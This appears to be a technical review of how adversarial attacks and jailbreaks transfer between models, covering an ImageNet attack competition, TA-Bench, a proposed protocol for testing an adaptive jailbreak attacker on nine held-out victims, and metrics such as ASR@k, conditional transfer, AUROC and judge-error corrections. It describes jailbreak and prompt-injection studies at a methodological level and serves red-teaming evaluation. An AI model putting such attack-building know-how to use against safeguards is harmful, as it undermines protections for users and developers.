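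Attackers couldn't query the defences or see their code. They knew the task, classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and had 1,000 practice images. The final 5,000 images were secret and had never appeared in a public dataset. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a limit on how far any pixel value could move (4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255) and gave it to the attack program. They trimmed any change that went over the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

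An attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images. With D as the set of defences, N as the number of images and yₖ as the correct label of image Iₖ, the score of attack *a* was:

score(a) = (1 / |D|N) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the second track, an attack scored only if the defence gave the chosen wrong label. Defences earned a point for each correct label. Programs that crashed or ran out of time on some images didn't count towards their opponents' scores. The published point totals imply that 105 defences and 145 attacks did count.

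A team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its attacks scored 78.2% and 40.2%, and its defence labelled 95.3% of attacked images correctly. Against the single attack that hurt it most, however, the same defence got only 11.8% right. The best worst-case result among the defences, 53.6%, belonged to the entry in 24th place. (How to average over victims is a question in its own right.)

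The secrecy was incomplete because three optional practice rounds let teams test their programs before the final. Rival teams' entries could therefore influence development, though only through scores. The victims were also less independent than one would assume from their number. The organisers chose ImageNet partly so that teams could reuse existing classifiers, and TSAIL computed its first attack on eight such models, including the organisers' baseline defence. The winning defence was also weak against later attacks, one of which made it assign the attacker's chosen label to 86.8% of images in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

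### TA-Bench and the comparisons it overturned

The competition compared finished programs, which made it hard to tell which ideas had made an attack strong. To identify those ideas, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark, TA-Bench, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They reimplemented more than 30 transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions.

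Ten image classifiers of varied design served as both surrogates and victims. The attacker computed the altered images on one classifier and tested them on the other nine. All the victims correctly labelled the 5,000 test images before they were altered. The attacker knew the victims' training data, which Jalwana and colleagues showed tends to make transfer look easier, but did not know how each victim resized and cropped its inputs. Many earlier papers had skipped this preprocessing. Restoring it raised the victims' average accuracy under a basic attack from 86.16% to 87.79%, so the earlier tests had slightly overstated the danger.

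Three methods, IR, VT and TAIG, were each presented as a new way of computing gradients, but all three also averaged the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image. When Li and colleagues added the same alterations and averaging to a plain attack, it beat all three.

Other methods had looked good because their inventors tested them with a weak optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into pixel changes). The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. NAA, ILA++ and FIA target a surrogate's inner layers.

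| Method | Basic optimiser, ten models | Strong optimiser, ten models | Strong optimiser, 15 new victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% | 52.65% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% | 53.48% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% | 52.96% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% | 62.92% |

All three helped the basic optimiser considerably. With the strong optimiser, only ILA++ still gave a small benefit, and that disappeared on 15 victims that the researchers had not used for tuning. The best combination of method and surrogate on the original victims reduced their accuracy to 18.61%, but reduced the new victims' accuracy only to 36.42%. The runner-up on the original victims, at 18.81%, did best on the new ones, at 30.81%. A uniformly tougher set of victims wouldn't have changed the order, though the new victims may also be tougher.

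Li and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on 500 separate images. But they seem to have chosen the strong optimiser using the main test images and the ten original models, so only the 15 extra victims test it on models that weren't used to choose it.

Wang and colleagues have since extended this work to over 100 attacks, tested on eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, and again found methods that failed to beat older baselines. They recommend saving attacked images as normal image files before testing, and reporting how much computation an attack needs. By default, they compute attacks on a single surrogate, ResNet-50, although Li and colleagues had found that rankings depend on the surrogate. For language models, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 jailbreak methods against ten victims with the same software and judge. Newer models that resisted most methods were still severely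 vulnerable to a few.

### A protocol with nine victims

Suppose a team has built an attacker that revises its jailbreak prompt after each answer, and wants to know how well it works on unfamiliar models. The team could divide nine victim models from four families as follows, counting OpenAI's models as one family.

| Victim | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Building | Cheap to query many times |
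| Llama 3.1 8B | Building | Stops the attack from relying on one company's safety training |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tuning | Larger sibling of a building victim |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tuning | Family absent from building |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Held out | Familiar family, new size |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Held out | Familiar family, new generation |
| gpt-oss-20b | Held out | New family, with weights the team can run itself |
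| gpt-oss-120b | Held out | New family, larger |
| GPT-5.5 | Held out | New family, behind the company's own defences |

Like the final test, the tuning pair covers both a new member of a familiar family and a new family. Settings that work only on close relatives of the victims used to build the attack should do badly on Gemma. No OpenAI model may serve as the attacker or as the judge that guides it, because the attack would then already contain information from the held-out family.

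The team also needs, say, 300 harmful requests, divided by topic into 150 for building, 50 for tuning and 100 for the final test. It then proceeds in order:

1. Write down the query budget, the judge, the victims' settings and the comparisons to be made. Chang and colleagues likewise fixed their predictions, and how they would read the results, before each experiment.
2. Develop the attacker on the two building victims.
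3. Choose its settings on the two tuning victims, then freeze the code.
4. Run it once on all nine victims with the 100 new requests. It may query each victim within its budget, but must not carry anything it learns over to the next case.
5. Run gpt-oss-20b a second time behind an input and output filter. This is a second condition for the same victim, not a tenth victim.
6. Test GPT-5.5 within a few days and record the dates and exact version. Repeat a failed run only for reasons written down in step 1, such as a service outage.

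Including the four familiar victims in the final test helps to show why success drops. If success on Qwen2.5-7B is already lower than it was during building, the new requests are the likely cause. A further drop on Qwen2.5-72B points to the change of model, and one on gpt-oss-20b points to the change of family. With 100 requests, each rate is uncertain by up to about 10 points either way, so small drops may be due to chance.

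The design's main weakness is that it has only one unseen family. Results on three OpenAI models can't show how well the attacker would do against models from another developer, such as Anthropic. If the budget allows, the team can hold out each family in turn, but it has to rebuild and retune the attacker from scratch each time.

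## How is the transfer of attacks across models measured?

The meaning of a claim that an attack "transfers 50% of the time" depends on the denominator and on whether the researchers tested the victim model with a finished prompt or with an attacker that could write new ones.

### Success on a single model

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the judge decides that the attack worked. For N test cases, with sᵢ equal to 1 if the attack succeeds in case i and 0 if it fails:

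ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

Researchers differ in what they count as a case, such as a single attempt or a whole scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants eventually broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when attempts are counted, but only about three times as vulnerable when scenarios are counted. The scenario count is closer to what a persistent crowd can achieve, although it depends on how long the crowd keeps trying.

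### Several attempts at the same request

ASR@k counts a request as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds:

ASR@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

An ASR reported without a number of attempts usually means ASR@1, which allows one attempt per request. Allowing more attempts can raise the rate substantially. *SEMA* (2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages before seeing any of the victim's replies. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 79.8% of requests with one attempt, 96.8% with five and 99.7% with twenty.

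When an attack is spread over several messages, it isn't obvious what counts as one attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) normally counts a whole conversation as one attempt and judges only the last answer, so that such attacks can be compared with single prompts. It also defines a version in which every turn is a chance to succeed, and states the turn limit separately from the number of attempts. Three conversations of up to seven turns count as three attempts, but the victim may receive as many as 21 messages.

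Researchers often collect more attempts than they need and want to know the success rate for a smaller number. Suppose they made m attempts at a request and k of them succeeded (k now counts successes, not attempts). The expected success rate for n attempts is:

1 − C(m−k, n) / C(m, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that n attempts, picked at random from the m, are all failures. With ten attempts and two successes, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of these contain only failures. The expected rate for five attempts is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The researchers then average this figure over all requests.

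A common shortcut is to treat k/m as the true chance of success and calculate 1 − (1 − k/m)ⁿ, which gives 67% here. Limbach and colleagues show in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that this estimate is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time. Over many batches of ten attempts, the shortcut would average 59%, while the counting formula would average the correct 67%. The estimate from a single batch can still be too high, as the 78% above would be, or too low.

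The counting formula works only if attempts are interchangeable. An attacker that revises its prompt after each answer should do better on its tenth attempt than on its first, so five attempts picked at random from ten don't show what it achieves in its first five. Successes within the first five have to be counted directly. The formula also can't be used to extrapolate from ten attempts to a hundred.

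### Raw transfer, conditional transfer and plain refusals

With transfer, each request has an outcome on two models. Let sᵢ be 1 if the attack on request i succeeds on the source, the model on which the attacker developed it, and let tᵢ be 1 if the same attack succeeds on the victim. Let rᵢ be 1 if the victim refuses the request when someone asks it plainly, with no attack. Three measures follow:

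- Raw transfer = Σ tᵢ / N
- Conditional transfer = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ
- Transfer on refused requests = Σ rᵢtᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Suppose an attacker writes one prompt for each of 100 requests, and 80 of the prompts succeed on a surrogate model. Of those 80, 40 also succeed on the victim, as do 5 that failed on the surrogate. Without an attack, the victim would answer 10 of the 100 requests, all of them among the 45 whose prompts succeeded on it, and refuse the other 90.

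| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transfer | (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% | How often does the victim comply if the attacker sends everything? |
| Conditional transfer | 40 / 80 | 50% | How likely is a prompt to work on the victim if it worked on the surrogate? |
| Transfer on refused requests | (45 − 10) / (100 − 10) | 39% | How often does the attack turn a refusal into an answer? |

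An attacker who tests prompts on the surrogate first would send the victim only the 80 that worked there, and half of them would succeed. Conditional transfer measures this attacker's success rate, but not the number of usable prompts.

Conditional transfer counts only the requests on which an attack succeeded against the source model, so it can make a weak attack look strong. *SEMA* compared several existing methods on 520 requests. ActorAttack succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on only 13.3% of requests, but its conditional transfer from Qwen2.5-3B was 71.1%. Jigsaw Puzzle succeeded on 58.7% of requests, but its conditional transfer was 55.5%. The ranking reverses because ActorAttack had worked on Qwen for only 8.8% of requests, about 46 of them, and most models can probably be led to answer these easily. ActorAttack had also written its prompts while interacting with GPT-4.1-mini, the supposedly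 new victim, so its 71.1% isn't a clean measure of transfer.

Conditional transfer is also unreliable when its denominator is small. FlipAttack, which reverses the text of the request, had a conditional transfer of 11.1% between the same two models. Its success rate on Qwen implies about nine successes, so the 11.1% represents one prompt. On a second collection of requests, FlipAttack never succeeded on Qwen, so its conditional transfer was undefined.

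The jailbreak survey *SoK* also uses a transfer ratio, which divides raw transfer by the success rate on the source. In the example, the ratio is 45/80, or 0.56. Unlike conditional transfer, it can exceed 1, because raw transfer also counts prompts that failed on the source. A high ratio may simply mean that the attack did badly on its source. In the survey's tests, DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, but its prompts succeeded on new victims only 11.42% of the time. LLM-Adaptive had the highest average transfer, 43.42%, but a ratio of 0.46.

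It matters whether the victim refuses the plain request, because a request it would have answered anyway should not count as a success for the attack. The formulas for success and transfer in *SoK* don't take this into account. Li and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem with images, since all their victims labelled the unaltered photographs correctly. Adding a victim that mislabelled some of those photographs would change the test set, so they reported the victims' accuracy instead of an attack success rate.

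For language models, researchers can keep only the requests that every victim refuses, or filter separately for each victim. The first option leaves fewer requests with each added victim, and the second tests victims on different requests. Either way, the plain request, without the attack, should get as many tries as the attack. A model that answers a plain request one time in ten will usually refuse it on a single try, but will probably answer it at least once in twenty tries.

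### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows the results for every pair of models. In most papers, each row is a source and each column is a victim. The row average then shows how well attacks from one source work on other models, and the column average shows how vulnerable one victim is to attacks from other models. Limbach and colleagues put victims in the rows and sources in the columns, so it helps to check the labels first.

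Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models on 630 combinations of a task and a planted injection, using copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted link or button. Part of their conditional transfer matrix is below, with each source's number of successes added.

| Source | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
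|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80 successes) | – | 90.0% | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56.2% | – | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26.0% | 39.2% | – | 29.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (104) | 56.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% | – |

The transfer matrix is strongly asymmetric. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 90.0% also worked on Claude, but only 56.2% of those that worked on Claude also worked on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an adversary can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on less robust ones.

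This experiment doesn't test that conclusion, though it may be right, because nobody developed the injections on any of the models. All six faced the same 630 cases. Both percentages count the same 72 cases, in which GPT-5 and Claude both clicked, but one divides them by 80 and the other by 128. Any model on which attacks rarely succeed will tend to have high numbers in its row, whatever the reason the attacks fail. Injections that worked on Llama 4 Maverick transferred slightly better on average than those that worked on Claude, but Llama completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its low number of clicks may reflect poor ability as an agent more than robustness.

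One remedy is to divide each entry by the overall attack success rate on the victim. The 630 injections worked on Claude 20.3% of the time and on GPT-5 12.7% of the time. After the division, the asymmetry between the two models disappears, because success on either one made success on the other about 4.4 times as likely as usual. The 88.8% for GPT-5's injections on DeepSeek-R1 is only about twice the usual rate, since DeepSeek clicked in 43% of all cases.

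Asymmetry in transfer is more informative when attackers develop separate attacks on each source model. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful injections from their competition and replayed them on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the injections that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, although they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Shared denominators can't explain this asymmetry. However, the Opus injections came from a minority of the scenarios, which may have been easier to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated transfer.

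Dziemian and colleagues also replayed attacks on the models they came from, which fills in the diagonal. Because models respond partly at random, many attacks failed the second time, even though each had already worked on that model once. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was at least 50%. The diagonal is a useful baseline for the rest of the row. If only 60% of a model's attacks work again on that model, a 50% success rate on another victim is a small drop.

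### What the researchers send to the new victim

The simplest experiment is to replay a fixed attack on another model and check whether the same text works there. *JailBound* did this with its prompts, and *ContextualJailbreak* did it with whole conversation templates.

Researchers can also run a trained attacker against a new victim. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but it writes new prompts, possibly for requests it has never seen. SEMA's attacker, for example, was trained against Llama 3.1 8B and had a success rate of 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini. The conditional transfer rate, which counts only prompts that had already worked on Llama, was 91.1%.

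A trained attacker may also use far more queries than a replayed prompt. Limbach and colleagues allowed their attacker 512 attempts per request on each new victim and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The attacker did not learn from earlier attempts, but a real adversary would still have to send all those prompts.

The attacker can also adapt to the new victim, either by revising prompts after seeing its answers or by training further on its responses. An attack that adapts no longer tests transfer alone, because some of its success comes from what it learned on the new victim. Limbach and colleagues tested this kind of training on a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defence. Their starting method succeeded on 25% of new requests, and the attacker they trained against that victim succeeded on 72%. Training on a different model might also have helped, so measuring how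 much of the gain was specific to the victim requires a comparison with an attacker trained elsewhere, like the earlier one on GLM-5.3-Flash.

A transfer test may change the request as well as the victim model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studies suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. The paper calls transfer intra-model when a suffix made for one request works on another request to the same model, and inter-model when it works on a different model, whether or not the request is new.

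### Averaging over victims

Suppose an attack has a success rate of 90% on each of four models from one family and 10% on one model from another. The mean over victims is (4 × 90 + 10) / 5 = 74%. If each family has equal weight, the mean is (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%. The minimum over victims is 10%.

The mean of 74% would be the right forecast if future victims resembled the test set, in which four in five models come from the first family. The family-weighted mean is a better forecast for a model from a randomly chosen developer, though two families are very few to generalise from. The minimum shows whether the attack works on every model tested, but it depends on a single victim and cannot rise as researchers add more victims.

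An average success rate can hide large differences between models. In *SoK*, the attacks LLM-Adaptive and ActorBreaker averaged about 58% and 61% over ten models. LLM-Adaptive exceeded 90% on six models and was at or below 5% on the other four, while ActorBreaker ranged from 25% to 79.5%. ActorBreaker would probably be more useful against an unfamiliar model.

The survey measures this spread with a concentration index. With αᵢ as the success rate on victim i:

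CIPA = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

The index is 1 if all success comes from one victim and 1/N if the attack does equally well on all N. Its inverse is roughly the number of victims over which the success is spread. LLM-Adaptive's 0.16 corresponds to about six victims, and ActorBreaker's 0.11 to about nine. But the index does not measure the level of success, so an attack that works 1% of the time on every victim gets the same value as one that works 90% of the time. It also counts siblings as separate models. In the example with four siblings, the index is 0.24, close to the minimum of 0.20 for five victims, even though the attack almost fails on the only other family.

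An average can also give some attacks or sources too much weight. When Dziemian and colleagues pooled all their replayed injections, Opus had a transfer rate of 2.5%. Most of the pool came from less robust models, so this rate mainly measures how Opus handles attacks that broke weaker victims. The pool also included the 44 injections that had originally broken Opus, and rerunning an attack on its own source isn't transfer. If at least half of those 44 worked again, they made up about a third or more of Opus's roughly 67 successes. Averaging the off-diagonal entries in the Opus column would exclude these reruns and weight each source equally.

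Results can also be averaged over surrogates. Li and colleagues first averaged the victims' accuracy for each surrogate, then reported the mean, best and worst of these averages. The strongest attack result is the relevant one for an attacker who can choose a surrogate well, while the mean describes an attacker who picks one at random. Researchers should publish the rate for each victim so that readers can calculate other summaries. *JailBound* does this and marks the victims from the same family as its surrogate.

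### Jailbreak strength and AUROC

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, and researchers count an answer as harmful if the score passes a threshold. This discards information about how harmful each answer is. In an example from Limbach and colleagues, four answers each score 0.49, so ASR@4 is 0% with a threshold of 0.5. If one answer instead scores 0.51 and the other three score 0, ASR@4 is 100%, although the answers are less harmful on average.

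Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, avoid this by measuring a prompt's strength, its mean score over m sampled answers:

strength = (1/m) · Σⱼ scoreⱼ

Angell and colleagues used ten answers per prompt. On Limbach and colleagues' two sets of answers, strength would be 0.49 and 0.13, whereas ASR@4 ranks the two sets in the opposite order. Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as successful on the victim if the highest of its ten scores was at least 0.5, which amounts to ASR@10 for a single prompt. Strength measures how reliably a prompt produces harmful answers, while the maximum shows whether it can produce any.

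Limbach and colleagues have a related measure, EVUS, which averages the expected success rate over every threshold and every number of attempts up to the maximum. It can distinguish between attacks that have the same ASR. On Qwen2.5-32B, six attacks reached an ASR of 100% on new requests with 512 attempts and a threshold of 0.5, but their EVUS ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

To test whether strength on a source predicts success on a victim, Angell and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be read as a probability:

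AUROC = P(strength of a prompt that succeeds on the victim > strength of one that fails there)

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one prompt that succeeds on the victim and one that fails, in which the successful prompt was stronger on the source. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the victim no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger than every unsuccessful one. Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source, and the first and third succeed on the victim. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The successful prompt is stronger in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75.

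Angell and colleagues calculated this for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, using 10,329 prompts made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests. They averaged the two directions for each pair of models to compare the result with a measure of similarity that has no direction. Averaging hides any difference between the directions, so a pair with 0.9 one way and 0.6 the other gets 0.75.

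AUROC does not measure how often attacks transfer. Even if only 1% of prompts succeed on a victim, AUROC can be close to 1, provided those prompts were the strongest on the source. It is useful to an attacker who can send only a few prompts and has to choose which ones. AUROC is undefined if all prompts succeed on the victim or all fail.

AUROC can be high even if two models don't share a particular weakness. Some requests are easier than others on almost any model, and some strategies work better than others, so an attack's strength on one model would help to predict its success on another even if the two models had little else in common. Calculating AUROC separately for each request would remove the first effect, and calculating it separately for each strategy would remove the second.

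## When can two attack success rates be compared?

An attack with a 65% success rate isn't necessarily stronger than one with a 40% success rate. It may have had more attempts, or the judge may have mistaken more of its failures for successes. The gap may also be due to chance.

### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on an old one survive for three years. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients. Nobody would accept that claim if the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients it had.

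They treat an ASR in the same way, as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. A threat model, in their more formal sense of the term, defines that probability through three components:

- **The success criterion** determines exactly which responses count as misbehaviour.
- **The distribution of goals** is the population of harmful requests that the test requests are meant to represent.
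- **The conditions** include the attacker's access, information and resources.

The probability of success also depends on how the researchers combine several attempts into one verdict per request. In practice, they approximate the success criterion with a fallible judge and the distribution of goals with a finite list of requests.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). More test cases reduce random error but can't fix a failure of either condition.

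A poor choice of requests can undermine the validity of an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one request that a model would clearly break the rules by complying with, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. Many only asked whether the model could help with something. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and it can't show that a model is weaker on politics than on crime unless the two sets of requests are equally hard.

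### One attempt against 392

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which uses gradients to choose text to add to a request. Their method varies the victim's sampling settings, such as temperature. They took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. GCG got one response per request. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

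To test whether sampling settings affected attack success, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random.

Attacks with the same success rate on one try can have very different rates after many tries. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one try or 49. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the rate with one try is still 20%, but almost all of them will succeed within 49 tries. Making the settings more random moved Llama part of the way from the first case to the second, by lowering the chance of success on many requests but raising it slightly above zero on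 others.

Simply repeating a plain request can therefore work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others did much worse. They had tried each plain request only once, and 31% succeeded. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

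### Matching the budgets

The obvious remedy is to give every attack the same number of tries. Limbach and colleagues did this for most attacks, allowing 512 responses per request. They also ran PAIR with a smaller budget of 90 prompts. Against Qwen2.5-32B, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests with the smaller budget and 68% with the larger one.

Attackers given the same number of responses in the final test may still have used different numbers overall. Limbach and colleagues' own attacker had already trained on the victim's responses. Their settings imply up to 256 responses per training request in each of six training cycles, or about 1,500 per request, and none of these count towards the 512. This matters less if the attacker later attacks thousands of new requests, because the training queries are then spread over all of them. Researchers should report training and test queries separately,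 and ideally show success rates at several query limits.

Attempting some cases more often than others can also distort the success rate within one experiment. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, distinguishes between pooling all attempts and averaging the success rates of individual cases. If one request succeeds in 45 of 90 attempts and another in none of 10, the pooled rate is 45% but the average is 25%.

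### How often judges are wrong

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful, and agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The labelling was fairly generous to the attacks, since even partial compliance or incorrect instructions could count as harmful.

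The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the score a response needed to count as harmful didn't solve the problem. Averaging several judges didn't either, because they tended to fail on the same responses.

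These results cover only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, so they don't show that judges are close to guessing on all responses. StrongREJECT had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals, which other judges would also have classified as safe. But errors on the flagged responses matter most, because those responses determine an ASR.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a victim that never gives a harmful response will appear to fail on 99% of requests after 512 attempts each. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, which can sample thousands of responses per request, had the highest success rate before they corrected for judge error and the lowest afterwards.

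The score at which a response counts as harmful can also change which attack looks better. Against Llama 3 8B, Limbach and colleagues found success rates of 95% for PAIR and 87% for GCG with a cut-off of 0.5, but 33% for PAIR and 53% for GCG with a cut-off of 0.8.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge. They compared a language model with the built-in judges of Garak, a popular program that tests language models for vulnerabilities. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for keywords. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of identical responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge.

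### Correcting for false positives

Limbach and colleagues checked their own results by having one author label responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8. The author labelled up to 100 for each combination of attack and victim, without knowing which combination had produced them. The share that were truly harmful is the judge's precision, p. If a request has K judged successes, the probability that at least one is real is:

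1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the judge's precision is 0.6, the probability that at least one judged success is real is 0.60 for a request with one judged success, 0.84 with two and 0.94 with three. The corrected ASR averages these probabilities over all requests, counting requests with no judged success as zero. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several judged successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

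The largest error that Limbach and colleagues report came from an existing attack, Inpainting, against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers. The judge flagged only 65 responses, so the author labelled all of them and didn't need the formula. The success rate was 36.7% by the judge's labels and 11.7% by the author's, which would be 22 and 7 of 60 requests. The judge therefore overstated success by 213%, which shouldn't be taken as a typical error.

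The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge repeatedly labels the same kind of safe answer as harmful, all three successes it reports on one request may be wrong, and 0.94 is too high. The formula also doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed, and its result in this case depends on one person's labels.

Precision measured on one victim can't be reused for another, even if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If half of a victim's responses are harmful, 95% of the flagged responses are actually harmful. If only 2% of the victim's responses are harmful, just 27% of the flagged ones are. False positives therefore tend to inflate the success rate by a larger proportion on more robust victims.

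### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Judges may also make different errors on different victims. Let α be the true success rate with one attempt per request, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags. The ASR will on average be:

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable victims and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

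| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

If B's true rate were 45%, its reported rate would still be 57%. B would be safer than A but look more vulnerable. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both victims.

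Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak by Andriushchenko and colleagues that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. According to a language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. If each judge had made the same errors on both models, the order should have stayed the same, apart from chance.

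Researchers can correct for such errors by having people label some responses that the judge flagged and some that it didn't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then solves the equation above for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For victim B in the table, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Using one set of labels for every victim assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on all of them, so comparing victims requires labels for each.

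### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect judge, repeating an experiment can give a very different result. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) built an arena in which an attacker tries to extract made-up secrets from a chatbot while a defence tries to stop it. Each run has 30 rounds, and the attacker receives hints based on earlier rounds. Three runs with the same attacker, defence and chatbot had success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. Someone who saw only the second run might conclude that the attack didn't work. Most of the other pairings had only one run.

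The average success rate over the three runs was 13%. At that rate, a run with no successes would occur only 1.4% of the time if the rounds were independent. More likely, the rounds within a run are linked, since an attacker that finds a good approach early can build on it. The three runs should therefore count as three observations rather than ninety.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives an idea of how many runs a comparison needs. AI agents repeatedly tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. At these rates, a single run of each would show Gemini ahead only 37% of the time and usually end in a tie. The study suggests running 100 trials and reporting a confidence interval.

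Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker or the victim. Claude's completion rate in the same study was too low because the researchers' program didn't retry when the service was overloaded. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, reports the rate of technical failures separately.

### Comparing victims on the same requests

One standard confidence interval for a success rate, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of p that solve:

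(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p) / N

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, N is the number of independent cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's image attack, VISTA, succeeded in 85 of 100 cases against Gemini-3.5-Flash, which gives an interval from 76.7% to 90.7%. Its one-point lead over another attack is therefore little evidence that VISTA is more effective.

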